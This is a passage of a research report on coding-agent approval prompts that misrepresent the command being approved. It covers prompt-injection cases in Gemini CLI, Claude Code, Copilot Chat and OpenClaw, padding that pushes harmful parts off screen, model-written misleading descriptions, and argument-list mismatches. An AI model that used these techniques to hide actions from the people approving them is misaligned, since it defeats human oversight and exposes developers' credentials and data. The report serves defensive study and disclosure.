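# Approval prompts that misrepresent the command being approved

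## How a proposed command becomes an approval prompt

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads and edits files and runs commands on a developer's machine. Many coding agents stop before a risky action and show an approval prompt, which asks the developer to allow or refuse that single action. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers disclosed a series of display mismatches, cases in which the prompt showed one action and the agent ran a different one after the developer had agreed.

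Coding agents have wide powers. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, a guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project, notes that they run shell commands, install packages, use the network and push code to shared repositories. Five products recur in the cases:

- Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which developers use mostly in a terminal.
- Gemini CLI is Google's open-source agent for the terminal.
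- Copilot Chat is the chat panel of GitHub Copilot in the editor Visual Studio Code; in agent mode it can edit files and run commands.
- Cursor is a code editor with its own agent.
- OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps. It is a general assistant, but it runs shell commands as the others do.

A coding agent joins a language model to an ordinary program, called the client. According to teaching slides from UT Austin, the model chooses the next step, Claude Code, the client, checks it against policy and routes it to a tool, and the operating system runs the process. The model only produces text, and nothing changes on disk until the client acts on that text, so the client is where an approval prompt can appear.

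The model reads a great deal of text that the developer did not write, which makes prompt injection possible. In a prompt injection, the model follows text in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an issue report, as if it were an instruction. In an example from OWASP, an attacker opens an issue in a project and hides instructions in it, a developer asks the agent to fix the issue, and the agent reads it and does what the attacker wrote. README files, error messages and release notes can also carry such instructions. Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a software vendor's summary of a ranking of risks, attributes the weakness to instructions and data sharing the model's context window, the text it works from, with nothing that firmly separates them. The first sign of trouble the developer sees may be a request to run a command.

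### One command in four forms

Suppose a developer asks an agent how long a file called `June notes.txt` is. The agent proposes running the standard program `wc` with the option `-l`, which counts the lines in a file. This command passes through four forms on its way from the model to the operating system.

| Form | What it holds in this example |
| --- | --- |
| Tool call from the model | Tool: `shell`. Command: `wc -l "June notes.txt"`. Description: "Count the lines in the June notes" |
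| Prompt text built by the client | "Allow this command?" followed by `wc -l "June notes.txt"` |
| Part visible on screen | The same text, if it fits and every character has a shape |
| Argument list | `wc`, then `-l`, then `June notes.txt` |

Here all four agree.

A tool call is structured text that names a tool and fills in its fields. In the example, the model writes both the command and the description, which are separate fields, and the format doesn't require them to match. A model that has read an injected instruction can put any command in the command field and "Count the lines in the June notes" in the description field. A developer who relies on the description then approves a command that does something different from what it says.

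The client builds the prompt text from the call, which creates two copies of the command, one to display and one for the shell to run. Changing only one copy can cause a mismatch. A client may shorten the displayed copy to fit a dialog box, remove control characters that would garble the terminal, or replace a full file path with a short name that is easier to read, while leaving the shell's copy unchanged.

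*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) describes the whole dialog as narrated by the agent, because the person approves a summary that the agent writes. That account best fits a prompt built on the description field. A client that prints the command field gives the reader much better evidence, but the model still chose every character of that string, and an attacker may have chosen them through the model.

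What the developer sees can differ from the prompt text even when the client has changed nothing. A terminal window with 24 rows cannot show a 60-line command all at once, and harmless-looking text or blank space can fill the visible rows. Terminals also process escape sequences, which are non-printing runs of characters that move the cursor or change a colour. Some Unicode characters have no visible shape. In each case, the prompt text may match the executed string character for character, so a test comparing the two would pass even though the developer sees the wrong thing.

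In the last step, the command string becomes an argument list, the ordered list of separate strings, starting with the program name, that the operating system receives when it starts a program. A shell, the program that interprets typed commands, usually does this conversion. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a tool with a common arrangement. The client first calls an approval callback, a function that asks the user to approve the command. It then passes the command to `/bin/sh -c`, which starts a shell to interpret the string, so that features such as pipes work. What runs can differ from what the user thought they approved if the shell interprets the string differently than the user did, or if the client passes on a command that has changed since the prompt appeared.

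### Command strings and argument lists

People tend to think of a command as a line of text, but the operating system starts a program from a list. On Linux and macOS the system call for this is `execve`, and it takes the path of a program and its argument list (often written argv). Quotation marks have no special meaning at that level, and spaces separate nothing. The shell has already used them to decide where one argument ends and the next begins:

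```
wc -l "June notes.txt"    gives   [wc] [-l] [June notes.txt]
wc -l June notes.txt      gives   [wc] [-l] [June] [notes.txt]
```

The quoted version counts the lines of one file. Without the quotes, `wc` looks for two files, `June` and `notes.txt`. The quotes alone change the length of the argument list and the files it refers to.

Besides splitting text, the shell replaces `*.txt` with the names of matching files and `$HOME` with the path of the user's home folder. A vertical bar connects the output of one program to the input of another, a `>` sends output to a file, and a semicolon separates one command from the next. One line can therefore start several programs, each with its own argument list.

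If a client builds the prompt by joining the argument list with spaces, both of the lists above come out as `wc -l June notes.txt`, and the reader cannot tell which of them will run. If it prints the original string, the characters are right, but the reader has to work out how the shell will interpret them, which for `*.txt` is impossible without knowing what is in the folder. A client can avoid ambiguity by printing the list with its boundaries marked, as in the brackets above. But a long chain of piped commands is hard to read in that form, and the list still doesn't show what a program does once it has started. `npm test` has an argument list of two items, and the script it runs may do almost anything. Weng treats the gap between a low-level event, such as an `execve` call, and what the event means to a person as the central technical problem in building a truthful prompt.

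Most coding agents keep the proposed command as a string. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) examined eight agents and found that all of them pass the approved text to a system shell. The study concerns automatic checkers, the part of a client that decides whether a command is safe enough to run without asking. A checker parses the string by its own rules to reach a verdict, and the shell then parses it again by different rules. Li recorded commands that the checker read as a single harmless program but the shell split in two. A person reading an approval prompt is in much the same position as the checker, but parses commands less reliably.

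An agent can also run commands without the shell. Li built a gate called ShellPlan that parses a restricted part of the Bash language once, checks the resulting plan, and starts the programs directly through `execve`, so the plan that was checked is the plan that runs. In Li's benchmark, agents completed 74 of 100 harmless tasks with the gate and 93 without it, with the losses concentrated in smaller models. ShellPlan only prevents disagreement between the checker and the shell. A client could still display the checked plan misleadingly on the screen.

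### No prompt, a misread prompt, a wrong prompt

An approval step can fail because no prompt appears. Some developers choose to skip prompts by using auto-accept modes, which OWASP warns let the agent act with the developer's full permissions. In other cases, a checker wrongly lets a command through. Li counted 171 public advisories about bypassed shell approval between July 2025 and October 2026, 113 in OpenClaw and 58 across ten other agents. The count gives a sense of how much trouble the approval step causes in general, but it doesn't measure how often prompts were wrong, because no prompt appeared in these bypasses.

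A person can also misread an accurate prompt. `git checkout .` resembles the command that switches between branches of a project, but it discards edits that the developer has not staged or committed. Even if the prompt displays the command in full, a hurried developer may approve it and lose an afternoon's work. Frequent prompts increase this risk because people get used to agreeing. Weng deliberately sets this problem aside and compares a truthful prompt to a hardware wallet, a device for approving payments whose screen guarantees that the details are correct but not that the owner understands them.

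This report is about a different kind of fault, the display mismatch. The developer may read every visible word, know the shell well and still approve a command they would otherwise have refused, because information they needed was missing from the screen or false. More care or training helps little, so whoever maintains the client has to fix the problem.

An attacker can encode a command so that it reads as a meaningless run of letters, which Weng lists among the ways to defeat an approval. If the prompt shows the encoded command in full, however, this is not a display mismatch, because the prompt is accurate even if the developer can't understand it. An attacker can also change the command after the developer approves it. This is a display mismatch, because the prompt was accurate when it appeared but a different action ran. Weng's proposed remedy, Consent Integrity, would have a trusted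 component build the prompt from the real action and refuse to run any other action under the same approval.

The fault is much older than coding agents. It is usually labelled *CWE-451*, "User Interface (UI) Misrepresentation of Critical Information", after its entry in MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of software flaw. The definition covers any interface that fails to represent critical information properly, so that someone can obscure or fake the information or its source. The entry dates from 2006, but much of it fits the recent cases. It mentions text cut off at the edge of a display and excess white space that moves the dangerous part out of view. Its examples include a chat program in which spaces hid a dangerous file extension, and a permission dialog that removed escape sequences from a file name and so requested permission for the wrong file.

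MITRE classifies CWE-451 as a broad class and asks analysts to look for a narrower entry before using it. The two entries directly beneath it cover look-alike letters and overlaid interface layers, as in clickjacking. Neither fits a command that a client has cut short or that blank lines have pushed out of sight. Many misrepresentation faults also result from another weakness, which may have its own CWE number, so a search for CWE-451 will probably miss some advisories about misleading approval prompts.

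### Why the prompt carries so much weight

Security guidance treats human approval as a defence against prompt injection. OWASP recommends requiring the user's explicit confirmation before privileged operations, so that a model can't trigger anything irreversible on its own. According to SC Media, this limits the harm when an injection gets past the other defences. Superblocks reports that the 2026 edition of OWASP's *Top 10 for LLM Applications* still lists human approval of consequential actions among the measures against injection. Google takes the same view of its Gemini products, and Checkmarx, which sells security testing for software, quotes its description of human approval as "a final safeguard" against what a successful injection might do.

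How often attackers get a harmful command as far as an approval prompt is less clear. The OWASP list ranks prompt injection first for the third year running, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that relatively few incidents have been recorded. According to Superblocks, three quarters of the ranking is based on practitioners' opinions and one quarter on 6,639 real incidents. The ranking therefore mainly reflects expert judgement about danger and doesn't measure how often harmful commands reach a prompt.

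As a defence against injection, an approval prompt matters most when earlier defences have failed and the model is already following an attacker's text. But the model also writes the command, and often the description beside it, so the person has to judge a misled agent by what that agent wrote. Weng's analysis starts by assuming that the attacker controls the agent's reasoning, tool calls, summaries and the characters it writes to the terminal. Under that assumption, a prompt protects the developer only if some part of the client that the model cannot influence controls how the command appears.

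In the OWASP (2026) announcement of the new list, its founder Steve Wilson argues that defenders should assume an AI system will sometimes be fooled and should put enforceable controls around what it can do. An approval prompt can be one of these controls, since a client can block every command until the developer answers. But the answer applies to the command that runs only if the code that shortens, cleans and displays the text represents that command accurately.

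## Gemini CLI, Claude Code and Copilot Chat: commands surrounded by blank space or text

Padding is blank space or harmless text that moves part of a command out of view. Between June and October 2025, two security companies reported padding or related display problems in three coding agents. Google fixed Gemini CLI within a month. Anthropic and Microsoft replied that the behavior reported to them was not a vulnerability.

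### Blank space in Gemini CLI

Google released Gemini CLI on June 25, 2025. Two days later Tracebit, a company that makes decoy credentials for catching intruders, told Google that the agent could run harmful commands without the developer noticing. Tracebit's *Research takeaway* describes an ordinary situation in which a developer downloads an unfamiliar project and asks the agent to explain it. Tracebit placed an injected instruction inside a long, familiar licence text, which the model would read to the end but an engineer would recognise and stop reading.

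The agent first asked to run `grep`, a text-search program, and the prompt showed that command accurately. The developer could approve it once or add `grep` to an allowlist, which let it run without another prompt for the rest of the session. Gemini CLI checked later commands against the list too loosely and accepted a line that began with `grep` but also ran another command. In Tracebit's demonstration, the rest of the line sent the developer's environment variables, which can include passwords and access keys, to a remote server.

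No approval prompt appeared for that line, so the blank space affected only what the developer saw afterwards. Gemini CLI prints the commands it runs, including those on the allowlist, and Tracebit expected a developer who saw the whole line to recognise it as malicious. Tracebit found by experiment that Gemini CLI stopped showing the line at a long run of blank characters, provided the command also produced output. The developer saw a search and its results, although the whole line had run.

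Tracebit points out that by then it was too late to stop the command. The blanks took away the user's chance to notice the theft and respond, for instance by replacing the stolen keys. The agent's log files would have been little help, since they seemed to hold what the user had typed but not the model's replies or tool calls. Strictly, the attack bypassed the approval prompt and left a misleading record of the command, rather than misrepresenting the command in the prompt. But the blanks hid text in the same way that padding can hide it in a prompt.

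Google initially rated the report low severity, raised the rating sharply on July 23 and released the fix, version 0.1.14, on July 25. Tracebit published three days later and advised everyone on an earlier version to upgrade. When it tried the same injection on the new version, the harmful part of the line was clearly visible, and the developer had to approve the additional programs before they could start. The new approval step matters more because it lets the developer refuse, but without the display fix, the developer might have made that decision after seeing only part of the line.

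Google mentions neither change in its statement to Tracebit. It describes a security model built on sandboxing, which confines a program to part of the machine, and notes that users without a sandbox see a permanent red warning. Tracebit confirms that it saw the warning during its tests, and adds that running without a sandbox was the default. Several other people found the allowlist flaw independently in the month before the repair, but Tracebit mentions no attack outside research. Tracebit also looked at OpenAI's Codex and at Claude and did not find them vulnerable, which it attributes to more robust command parsing and to models that seemed to resist the injection better.

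### When text leaves the screen

If the question and its options take up 6 rows of a terminal 100 columns wide and 40 rows high, 34 rows remain for the command. A command of 5,000 characters needs 50 rows. When the client prints all of it and puts the question underneath, the terminal shows only the last 40 rows, so the first 16 rows of the command, or 1,600 characters, are above the top edge.

For a command of *L* characters on a terminal of *W* columns and *H* rows, where the question takes *Q* rows:

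```
rows out of view = (L / W, rounded up) - (H - Q)
```

A result of zero or less means that the whole command fits. The same 5,000 characters fare very differently in other windows:

| Columns × rows | Rows left for the command | Rows needed | Rows out of view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 × 24 | 18 | 63 | 45 |
| 100 × 40 | 34 | 50 | 16 |
| 100 × 56 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 200 × 40 | 34 | 25 | 0 |

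An attacker doesn't need to know the size of the developer's window, because padding that overflows a large window also overflows a small one. The formula also assumes that every row is full, but a line break ends a row with a single character, so 34 blank rows take up as much of the screen as 3,400 letters. If a box uses 4 of the 100 columns for its sides, the 5,000 characters take up 53 rows instead of 50.

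A client that wraps long lines prints the whole command. The start may move off the top of the window, but the developer can usually scroll up to it. A client that clips prints only what fits in a fixed space, so the end of the command is missing, and scrolling in the terminal won't reveal it because it was never printed.

To hide the harmful part of a command, padding has to go after it in a client that wraps long lines and before it in a client that clips them. Tracebit put blanks before the harmful part, and the end of the line disappeared. This is consistent with clipping, but Tracebit reports only the effect, not the code that caused it.

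Clipping is a form of truncation, which also occurred in some of the OpenClaw cases and in other agents. The code editor Zed used to show only the first line of a multi-line command and the number of lines left out. *agent: Fix terminal command truncation in confirmation dialogs*, by Cárdenas, Leal and dino, changed Zed to show every command in full, with scrolling for those above about 20 lines so that the buttons stay in view. The thread *Approval only showing start of command*, in OpenAI's user forum, contains a similar complaint that Codex's prompt showed only the start of a chained command. The reply that called this a known limitation came from an AI support agent, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI knew or planned.

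Developers cannot always scroll up in a client that wraps, either. Many full-screen terminal programs draw on the alternate screen, for which terminals normally keep no history. Gemini CLI moved to it in version 0.15.0. According to Google's *Making the terminal beautiful one pixel at a time*, the full chat history is available in the standard terminal after the user exits. During the session, when the prompts appear, the developer can scroll back only as far as the client allows.

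### Lies-in-the-Loop

Checkmarx named its attack on Claude Code "Lies-in-the-Loop", a play on "human in the loop", the usual term for a system that waits for a person's approval. Security Boulevard covered the work in September 2025 in *Checkmarx Surfaces Lies-in-the-Middle Attack to Compromise AI Tools*. Checkmarx had sent Anthropic two reports in late August. One was about how Claude Code built shell commands from file names, which let a carefully named file in a project add its own command. The other was about the approval prompt.

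In Checkmarx's *Bypassing AI Agent Defenses With Lies-In-The-Loop*, a developer asks Claude Code to deal with a GitHub issue written by a stranger. Text in the issue leads the model to propose a command that starts with a harmful part and continues with a very long harmless passage. Claude Code prints the whole command, but the wrapped passage fills the window and pushes the harmful part off the top. In these demonstrations, the harmful part only opens the Windows calculator. The full command was visible when Checkmarx made the terminal taller, so Claude Code had not cut any of it.

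The contents of the passage mattered as well as its length. One version was written as a security review that warned of a serious flaw in the developer's own code and offered to fix it. A developer who had not scrolled up would have thought it responsible to press Enter.

Checkmarx reports that every developer it tested approved the command. It doesn't say how many there were or how it chose them, and no comparison group saw an unpadded prompt. The test shows that competent people can fall for the attack, but not how often they would. Checkmarx also cautions that models behave differently from run to run, so the injected text will not produce the same prompt every time.

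A follow-up, Checkmarx's *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging*, adds that an attacker can put harmless text before the command as well as after it, which makes scrolling to the top a weaker defence. On the terminal of 100 columns and 40 rows, a 10,000-character command takes up 100 rows. The developer sees the last 34 above the question, and jumping to the top shows the first 40. The developer sees the 26 rows in between only by scrolling through them.

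In the follow-up, Checkmarx also found that injected text could influence the one-line description that Claude Code prints with a command to summarise what the agent is trying to do. Checkmarx admits that it doesn't know how Claude Code produces this description. According to Google's *Shell tool (run_shell_command)*, the model must supply a command and may add a description, which Gemini CLI shows to the user for confirmation. Because the same model writes both, the description is not an independent check on the command.

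When padding pushes the command off the screen, the description matters more than it should, because a short, plausible sentence beside the question may be all the developer reads about the action.

Neither of Checkmarx's reports gives the versions of Claude Code that it tested, and neither describes an attack outside its own research.

### Formatting in Copilot Chat

Copilot Chat formats text with Markdown, a notation in which punctuation marks produce headings, italics and boxes of code. A client that treats a command as Markdown can change how the command looks. Suppose an agent proposes this:

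```
wc -l *draft*
```

In the shell, `*draft*` matches every file with "draft" in its name, but in Markdown the asterisks mean italics. A client that rendered the command as Markdown would show *draft* without the asterisks, and the reader would think the command counts the lines of one file called `draft`. Clients normally avoid this by putting commands in a code block, where punctuation has no special meaning, and neutralising any characters that could end the block early.

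Checkmarx found that Copilot Chat did not neutralise Markdown properly. It demonstrated this by typing the instructions to the agent directly, without hiding them in outside material. The approval prompt showed the command in a code block, with every character visible. After the user approved or skipped the command, Copilot Chat displayed the same text as formatted Markdown. Checkmarx accepts that this created no additional risk for the decision, since the user had already made it.

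The more serious attack in the follow-up is hypothetical. If a client formatted the text before the user answered the prompt, injected Markdown could close the real code block, push the command out of view and open another block containing a harmless command. Checkmarx guesses that an agent with this fault exists or will exist, but doesn't name one. Summaries can obscure the fact that this attack is hypothetical. For example, Infosecurity Magazine's *New "Lies-in-the-Loop" Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs* states that injected content can, in some cases, replace dangerous commands with harmless ones on screen, and only later mentions that Copilot Chat's formatting changed after approval.

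### The replies from Anthropic and Microsoft

Anthropic classed both August reports as "Informative" and outside its threat model, the set of attacks it commits to defending against. On the file-name report, it noted that Claude Code had shown a confirmation prompt before running anything. On the padded prompt, it answered that "users are responsible for carefully reviewing all permission prompts", and that this includes scrolling up to see the whole prompt. It did invite Checkmarx to report any method that ran a command without the user's consent. Anthropic later took a similar position on symbolic links, file system entries that redirect reads and writes to another path.

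There is a good case for this position. Claude Code printed the whole command and ran nothing until the developer approved it. Any harmful command can run if the user approves it without reading it, so a company that counted every mistaken approval as a vulnerability would struggle to define the limits of its responsibility. Checkmarx disagreed with the decision but described Anthropic's explanations as consistent and clear.

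The attacker decides how much text the developer has to review. Ten thousand characters is roughly 1,700 words of English, which would take several minutes to read carefully, and the attacker can easily add more. A developer also has little reason to scroll up if the visible part looks complete. Checkmarx compares the attack to phishing, though fewer people have heard of this attack.

Anthropic was right that the attack did not get around the prompt. But the prompt is there partly for cases where the model has been misled, and here the misled model could control which part of its command the developer saw first. Developers can't change how Claude Code lays out a long command, however carefully they read it, so it was reasonable to ask Anthropic to change the layout, whether or not it called the problem a vulnerability.

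Microsoft received Checkmarx's report on October 15, 2025, and closed it on November 4 without a fix. Microsoft explained in its letter that the behaviour required multiple non-default user actions and did not reproduce reliably across environments, and that the product included warnings. It also cited "Workplace Trust", probably a slip for Workspace Trust, the Visual Studio Code feature that prompts users to say whether they trust a folder. Under that principle, Microsoft assumes that users review and trust the code they choose to run. It still passed the finding to its engineers so they could look for ways to make the behaviour clearer to users.

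Microsoft's decision is easier to defend than Anthropic's, since nothing in the Copilot Chat demonstration misled anyone before they answered the prompt. The argument from trust is weaker, because a developer may have good reason to trust the code in a folder, but that is no reason to trust an issue report or web page that the agent reads later.

A developer who looks back through the chat to find out what ran will see the formatted version. Google had repaired a comparable fault in Gemini CLI, where the misleading text also appeared too late to affect a decision. In Copilot Chat, the user's protection depended on the prompt appearing in plain code before the formatting was applied. If a redesign of the chat panel reversed that order, the hypothetical attack could become real.

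### Length limits, borders and descriptions

Checkmarx suggests several repairs and considers none of them sufficient alone. The simplest is to limit the length of a prompt, but a fixed character limit would not reliably prevent overflow. A command of 3,000 characters fits the terminal of 100 columns and 40 rows but overflows one of 80 columns and 24 rows by 20 rows. A short command with many line breaks can overflow either. The client would do better to count rows after wrapping the text, using the current window size.

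It must then decide what to do with a command that doesn't fit. If it cuts the command short, the user still won't see all of it. Refusing the command is safer but interferes with ordinary work, because agents sometimes put a whole script into one command. Checkmarx proposes splitting long commands into smaller ones, each with its own prompt. Each would be easier to read, but users would get more prompts, which would strengthen their habit of agreeing.

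Claude Code keeps a list of recently blocked actions, from which the user can approve one after all. Since October 30, 2026, according to the release notes from Anthropic (2026), Claude Code has refused that approval if the user can't read the action in full, including when the terminal is too short to show it. The length limit therefore depends on the user's screen. Claude Code now does part of a job that Anthropic's 2025 reply had left to the user, though the note covers only this list and not approval prompts in general.

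Clearer borders address a different confusion, about which text belongs to the command. In Checkmarx's tests, only a thin line separated a Claude Code prompt from the conversation around it, so injected text inside the prompt could pass for the agent's own remarks. Copilot Chat's panel made the boundary more obvious. With a strong border, a missing top edge also hints that there is more above, but a hurried developer may not notice. A line next to the buttons that read "50 rows, 34 shown" would be harder to miss, provided that only the client could write it.

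Checkmarx proposes that the client derive descriptions only after it has assembled the whole prompt, so that they reflect what the command will do. This would stop the model from writing "Count the lines in the June notes" beside an unrelated command. But if a second language model summarises the finished command, the attacker's text in that command may mislead it too. Checkmarx makes the same point about using a model to screen prompts for signs of attack.

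A conventional program can't follow injected instructions, but it can misjudge a command. For example, `find` normally searches for files, but with the option `-delete` it removes the ones it finds. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes*, a third-party copy of the release notes, lists a fix for this kind of mistake. Claude Code's transcript, the running record of a session, had summarised commands that delete or overwrite files as a search or a read. The notes also list a fix for the opposite error, in which prompts for some commands that didn't contain the deletion program `rm` showed a misleading warning about dangerous deletion. A derived description removes the attacker's wording, but the developer still needs to see the command.

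Anthropic has moved towards showing the command itself in at least one case. Until October 22, 2026, Claude Code presented `sed -i` commands, which edit a file in place, as a simulated preview of the edit. Now it uses the standard prompt and runs the command as written. The preview was probably easier to read, but it was the client's prediction of the command's effect.

### Changes since the 2025 reports

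Claude Code's prompts are now easier to inspect than the ones Checkmarx tested. One release made dialogs that overflow the terminal scrollable with the keyboard and mouse wheel, in or out of full-screen mode, according to changelogs-info's *claude code*, another copy of the release notes. A developer can now reach the hidden rows of a long prompt without enlarging the window, but still has to realise that they are there.

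Anthropic has also repaired a fault in the transcript that resembles the one in Gemini CLI. A line that starts with `#` is a comment, which the shell ignores:

```
# Count the lines in the June notes
wc -l "June notes.txt"
```

Before version 2.1.113, released on April 17, 2026, Claude Code's transcript did not show the full command when a multi-line command began with a comment. The developer could see only the model's comment and not the command that ran. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) describes the fix as "closing a UI-spoofing vector", so by then Anthropic was treating at least some misleading displays as a security matter. Four days earlier, it had changed what Claude Code displays when the agent writes a file that consists of one very long line. Claude Code now truncates the line on screen instead of spreading it over many pages, which spares the developer unreadable text but hides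 some of what the agent wrote.

Google has kept the separate description field in Gemini CLI but tightened the check that Tracebit bypassed. The client now validates each part of a chained command and blocks the whole chain if it disallows any part. Google's *Gemini CLI release notes* (2026) also list further work on shell validation in May 2026 and a stricter policy on untrusted folders in September. Google added new forms of sandboxing during the year, in keeping with its statement to Tracebit. Checkmarx thought sandboxing might be the best protection, but doubted that a coding agent could be properly confined and remain useful.

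It is less certain whether Copilot Chat has been fixed. The formatting fault was still present when Checkmarx's timeline ended on November 4, 2025, and Microsoft did not commit to a change or a date in its letter.

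## OpenClaw: prompts that shortened or rewrote the command

Between February and May 2026, OpenClaw's maintainers fixed five bugs in which the approval prompt left out or altered part of the command. Claude Code had printed the whole padded command, so a developer with a tall enough terminal could have read all of it, but a taller terminal would not have revealed what OpenClaw's prompts omitted or changed. None of the five advisories mentions an attack outside research.

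### Who asks and who approves

OpenClaw has a gateway and, optionally, one or more nodes. The gateway is the central program that applies the security policy and connects people, the agent and other machines. A node is a paired device, such as a Mac or a Windows PC, that runs commands for the gateway. Anyone who has authenticated to the gateway counts as an operator.

OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the project's current documentation, describes what happens when a command on a node needs approval:

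1. The agent, or another program with access to the gateway, requests a command. OpenClaw's code names this request `system.run`.
2. OpenClaw prepares a plan that contains the exact argument list, the working directory (the folder in which the command will run) and the session.
3. The gateway stores the plan in an approval record and sends the request to the operators' apps, which include a macOS app and a web page, the Control UI.
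4. An operator allows or refuses the request.
5. If the operator allows it, the gateway forwards the stored plan to the node, which checks the current policy again before starting the command.

If the requester edits the command or the folder after requesting approval, the gateway discards the edit and forwards the stored values. If the environment variables have changed, it rejects the request. When a request can't reach any approval screen, OpenClaw refuses it by default.

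The person who approves a command may not be the person who gave the agent its task. A teammate can message the agent, and an operator elsewhere can answer the resulting approval prompt on a phone. That operator knows less about the task than a developer at a terminal, and so depends more on the text of the prompt.

Until late February 2026, OpenClaw recorded the displayed text, rather than the argument list, as the thing approved. An approval covered any request that produced the same text, even though the node ran the argument list. Several of the five faults depended on the difference between the text and the list.

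They affected only people who had turned approvals on. By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the gateway and on nodes without asking.

### The five advisories

The table lists the advisories in the order they were fixed. GHSA identifiers refer to advisories on GitHub, and CVE identifiers refer to entries in the public catalogue of known flaws. OpenClaw's version numbers roughly follow the calendar, so 2026.2.21 dates from about February 21, 2026. The scores use version 4 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10.

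| Advisory | Affected versions | Fixed in | Severity | What the prompt showed | What ran |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GHSA-5v6x-rfc3-7qfr, CVE-2026-22168 | Up to 2026.2.19-2 | 2026.2.21 | 8.5, high | The start of a Windows command | The command with all its trailing arguments |
| GHSA-6rcp-vxwf-3mfp, CVE-2026-32052 | Up to 2026.2.23 | 2026.2.24 | 5.8, medium | A short script for the shell | The script with the arguments that followed it |
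| GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq, CVE-2026-32065 | Up to 2026.2.24 | 2026.2.25 | 5.7, medium | A program name without its trailing space | The program whose name ends in that space |
| GHSA-rw39-5899-8mxp, CVE-2026-32971 | Up to 2026.3.8 | 2026.3.11 | 7.3, high | An inner command | The outer program wrapped around it |
| GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9, CVE-2026-53829 | All before 2026.5.18 | 2026.5.18 | 8.5, high | The start of a long command | The whole command |

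### Arguments missing from the prompt

A related fault came shortly before these five. A `system.run` request carried the command twice, as text and as an argument list. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-26325*, an entry from Croatia's computer emergency team, OpenClaw could check one command against its policy and then run a different one. Version 2026.2.14 added checks at both the gateway and the node that required the two copies to agree. The next two faults occurred despite that requirement because OpenClaw accepted incomplete text as a match for the full list.

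The first involved `cmd.exe`, the traditional Windows shell. With the option `/c`, it runs everything after the option as a command. Take this harmless list, in which `echo` prints the words that follow it:

```
[cmd.exe] [/c] [echo] [June] [notes]
```

Windows prints "June notes", but a routine that treats only the first item after `/c` as the command produces the text `echo` and loses the rest. *GHSA-5v6x-rfc3-7qfr* (2026), from OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes an attack that uses this kind of mismatch. An operator has approved a harmless text, and a request then adds arguments that the text doesn't include. The attacker needed operator access to the approval process and a paired Windows node.

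MITRE's *CVE-2026-22168* mentions mismatched audit logs as part of the fault, so an operator who became suspicious later and checked OpenClaw's record of past commands would also have found only the harmless text.

The severity of this flaw is uncertain. GitHub's advisory scores it 8.5, but Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-22168* (2026) reproduces a score of 7.1 from VulnCheck, the company that registered the flaw. VulnCheck counted only the loss of confidential data, which is odd for a flaw that let an attacker run commands. GitHub also counted damage to the system and its data. Both scored the flaw as requiring no user participation, although the attack relies on an approval.

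The second fault involved Unix shells such as `sh`. The string after `-c` acts as a short script, and the shell makes any later items available to it under the names `$0`, `$1` and so on:

```
[sh] [-c] [wc -l "$1"] [counter] [notes.txt]
```

Here `counter` becomes `$0`, a label that the shell uses in error messages, and `notes.txt` becomes `$1`, so the command counts the lines in `notes.txt`. If the prompt shows only the script, the operator sees `wc -l "$1"` and can't tell which file the command will read. A script can also run its arguments as commands, in which case the prompt leaves out the commands themselves. GCVE's *GHSA-6RCP-VXWF-3MFP* (2026), a copy of the advisory in another public database, describes such hidden commands running under misleading approval text.

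*GHSA-6rcp-vxwf-3mfp*, an analysis by the security company Miggo, traces the fault through OpenClaw's code. One function built the display text from the script alone. Another, which was supposed to compare the text with the arguments, failed to detect the difference. A third passed the incomplete text to the macOS app, which displayed it without checking it.

When a script is followed by further arguments, OpenClaw now builds the approval text from the full argument list and rejects any request whose text contains only the script. The release notes list a separate change to the macOS app, which now receives the full text and compares it with the arguments itself. The fixed version was available by February 25, and GitHub published the advisory on March 3, so users had about six days to upgrade before the details became public.

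### Two argument lists with the same text

The third fault came from tidying up spaces. Suppose a client trims each argument, which means removing any spaces at its ends, and then joins the arguments with single spaces:

| Argument list | Text after trimming and joining | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `[wc] [-l] [June notes.txt]` | `wc -l June notes.txt` | Counts the lines in one file |
| `[wc] [-l] [June] [notes.txt]` | `wc -l June notes.txt` | Counts the lines in two files |
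| `[wc ] [-l] [June notes.txt]` | `wc -l June notes.txt` | Starts a program whose name is `wc` followed by a space |

Joining alone makes the first two rows identical, as in the earlier example of the June notes. Each of the text's three spaces could be a boundary between arguments or part of an argument, so even without trimming, the text could come from 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different lists. With trimming, the number of possible lists is unlimited, because a client can remove any number of spaces from the end of an argument and still produce the same text.

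Putting quotation marks around every argument that contains a space solves only part of the problem. A client that did this would print `wc -l "June notes.txt"` for the first row, which distinguishes it from the second. But if the client trims first, the program name in the third row no longer contains a space and gets no quotation marks, so the first and third rows still look alike.

On Linux and macOS, a file name may end in a space, so `wc` and `wc` followed by a space can be different programs. OSV's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026) describes a fault in OpenClaw, which trimmed the arguments when it built the approval text but ran the untrimmed list. OpenClaw also used that text to record what the operator had approved, so an approval for the ordinary program would match a request for the other one. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-32065* (2026), an attacker had to influence the argument list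 and reuse an approval. These conditions help explain why the fault has the lowest score of the five.

A copy of the changelog in OpenClaw's *fix(security): harden approval-bound node exec cwd handling* describes two changes in version 2026.2.25. OpenClaw now matches an approval to the exact argument list, and it keeps the spaces in the displayed text. With the space preserved, the third row would read `wc  -l June notes.txt`, and few people would notice the second space after `wc`. The exact match matters more because it prevents an attacker from reusing an old approval even if nobody notices that space, but an operator who receives a new request still has to spot it.

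OpenClaw still joins arguments with single spaces in one place, the check that compares them with an allowlist rule's pattern. Operators can use these patterns to restrict which arguments a rule allows. A hand-written rule meant for the file `June notes.txt` would therefore also allow the command that reads two files, `June` and `notes.txt`. Rules that OpenClaw generates when an operator chooses to always allow a command don't have this problem, because they match the exact list of arguments.

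### An inner command shown without its wrapper

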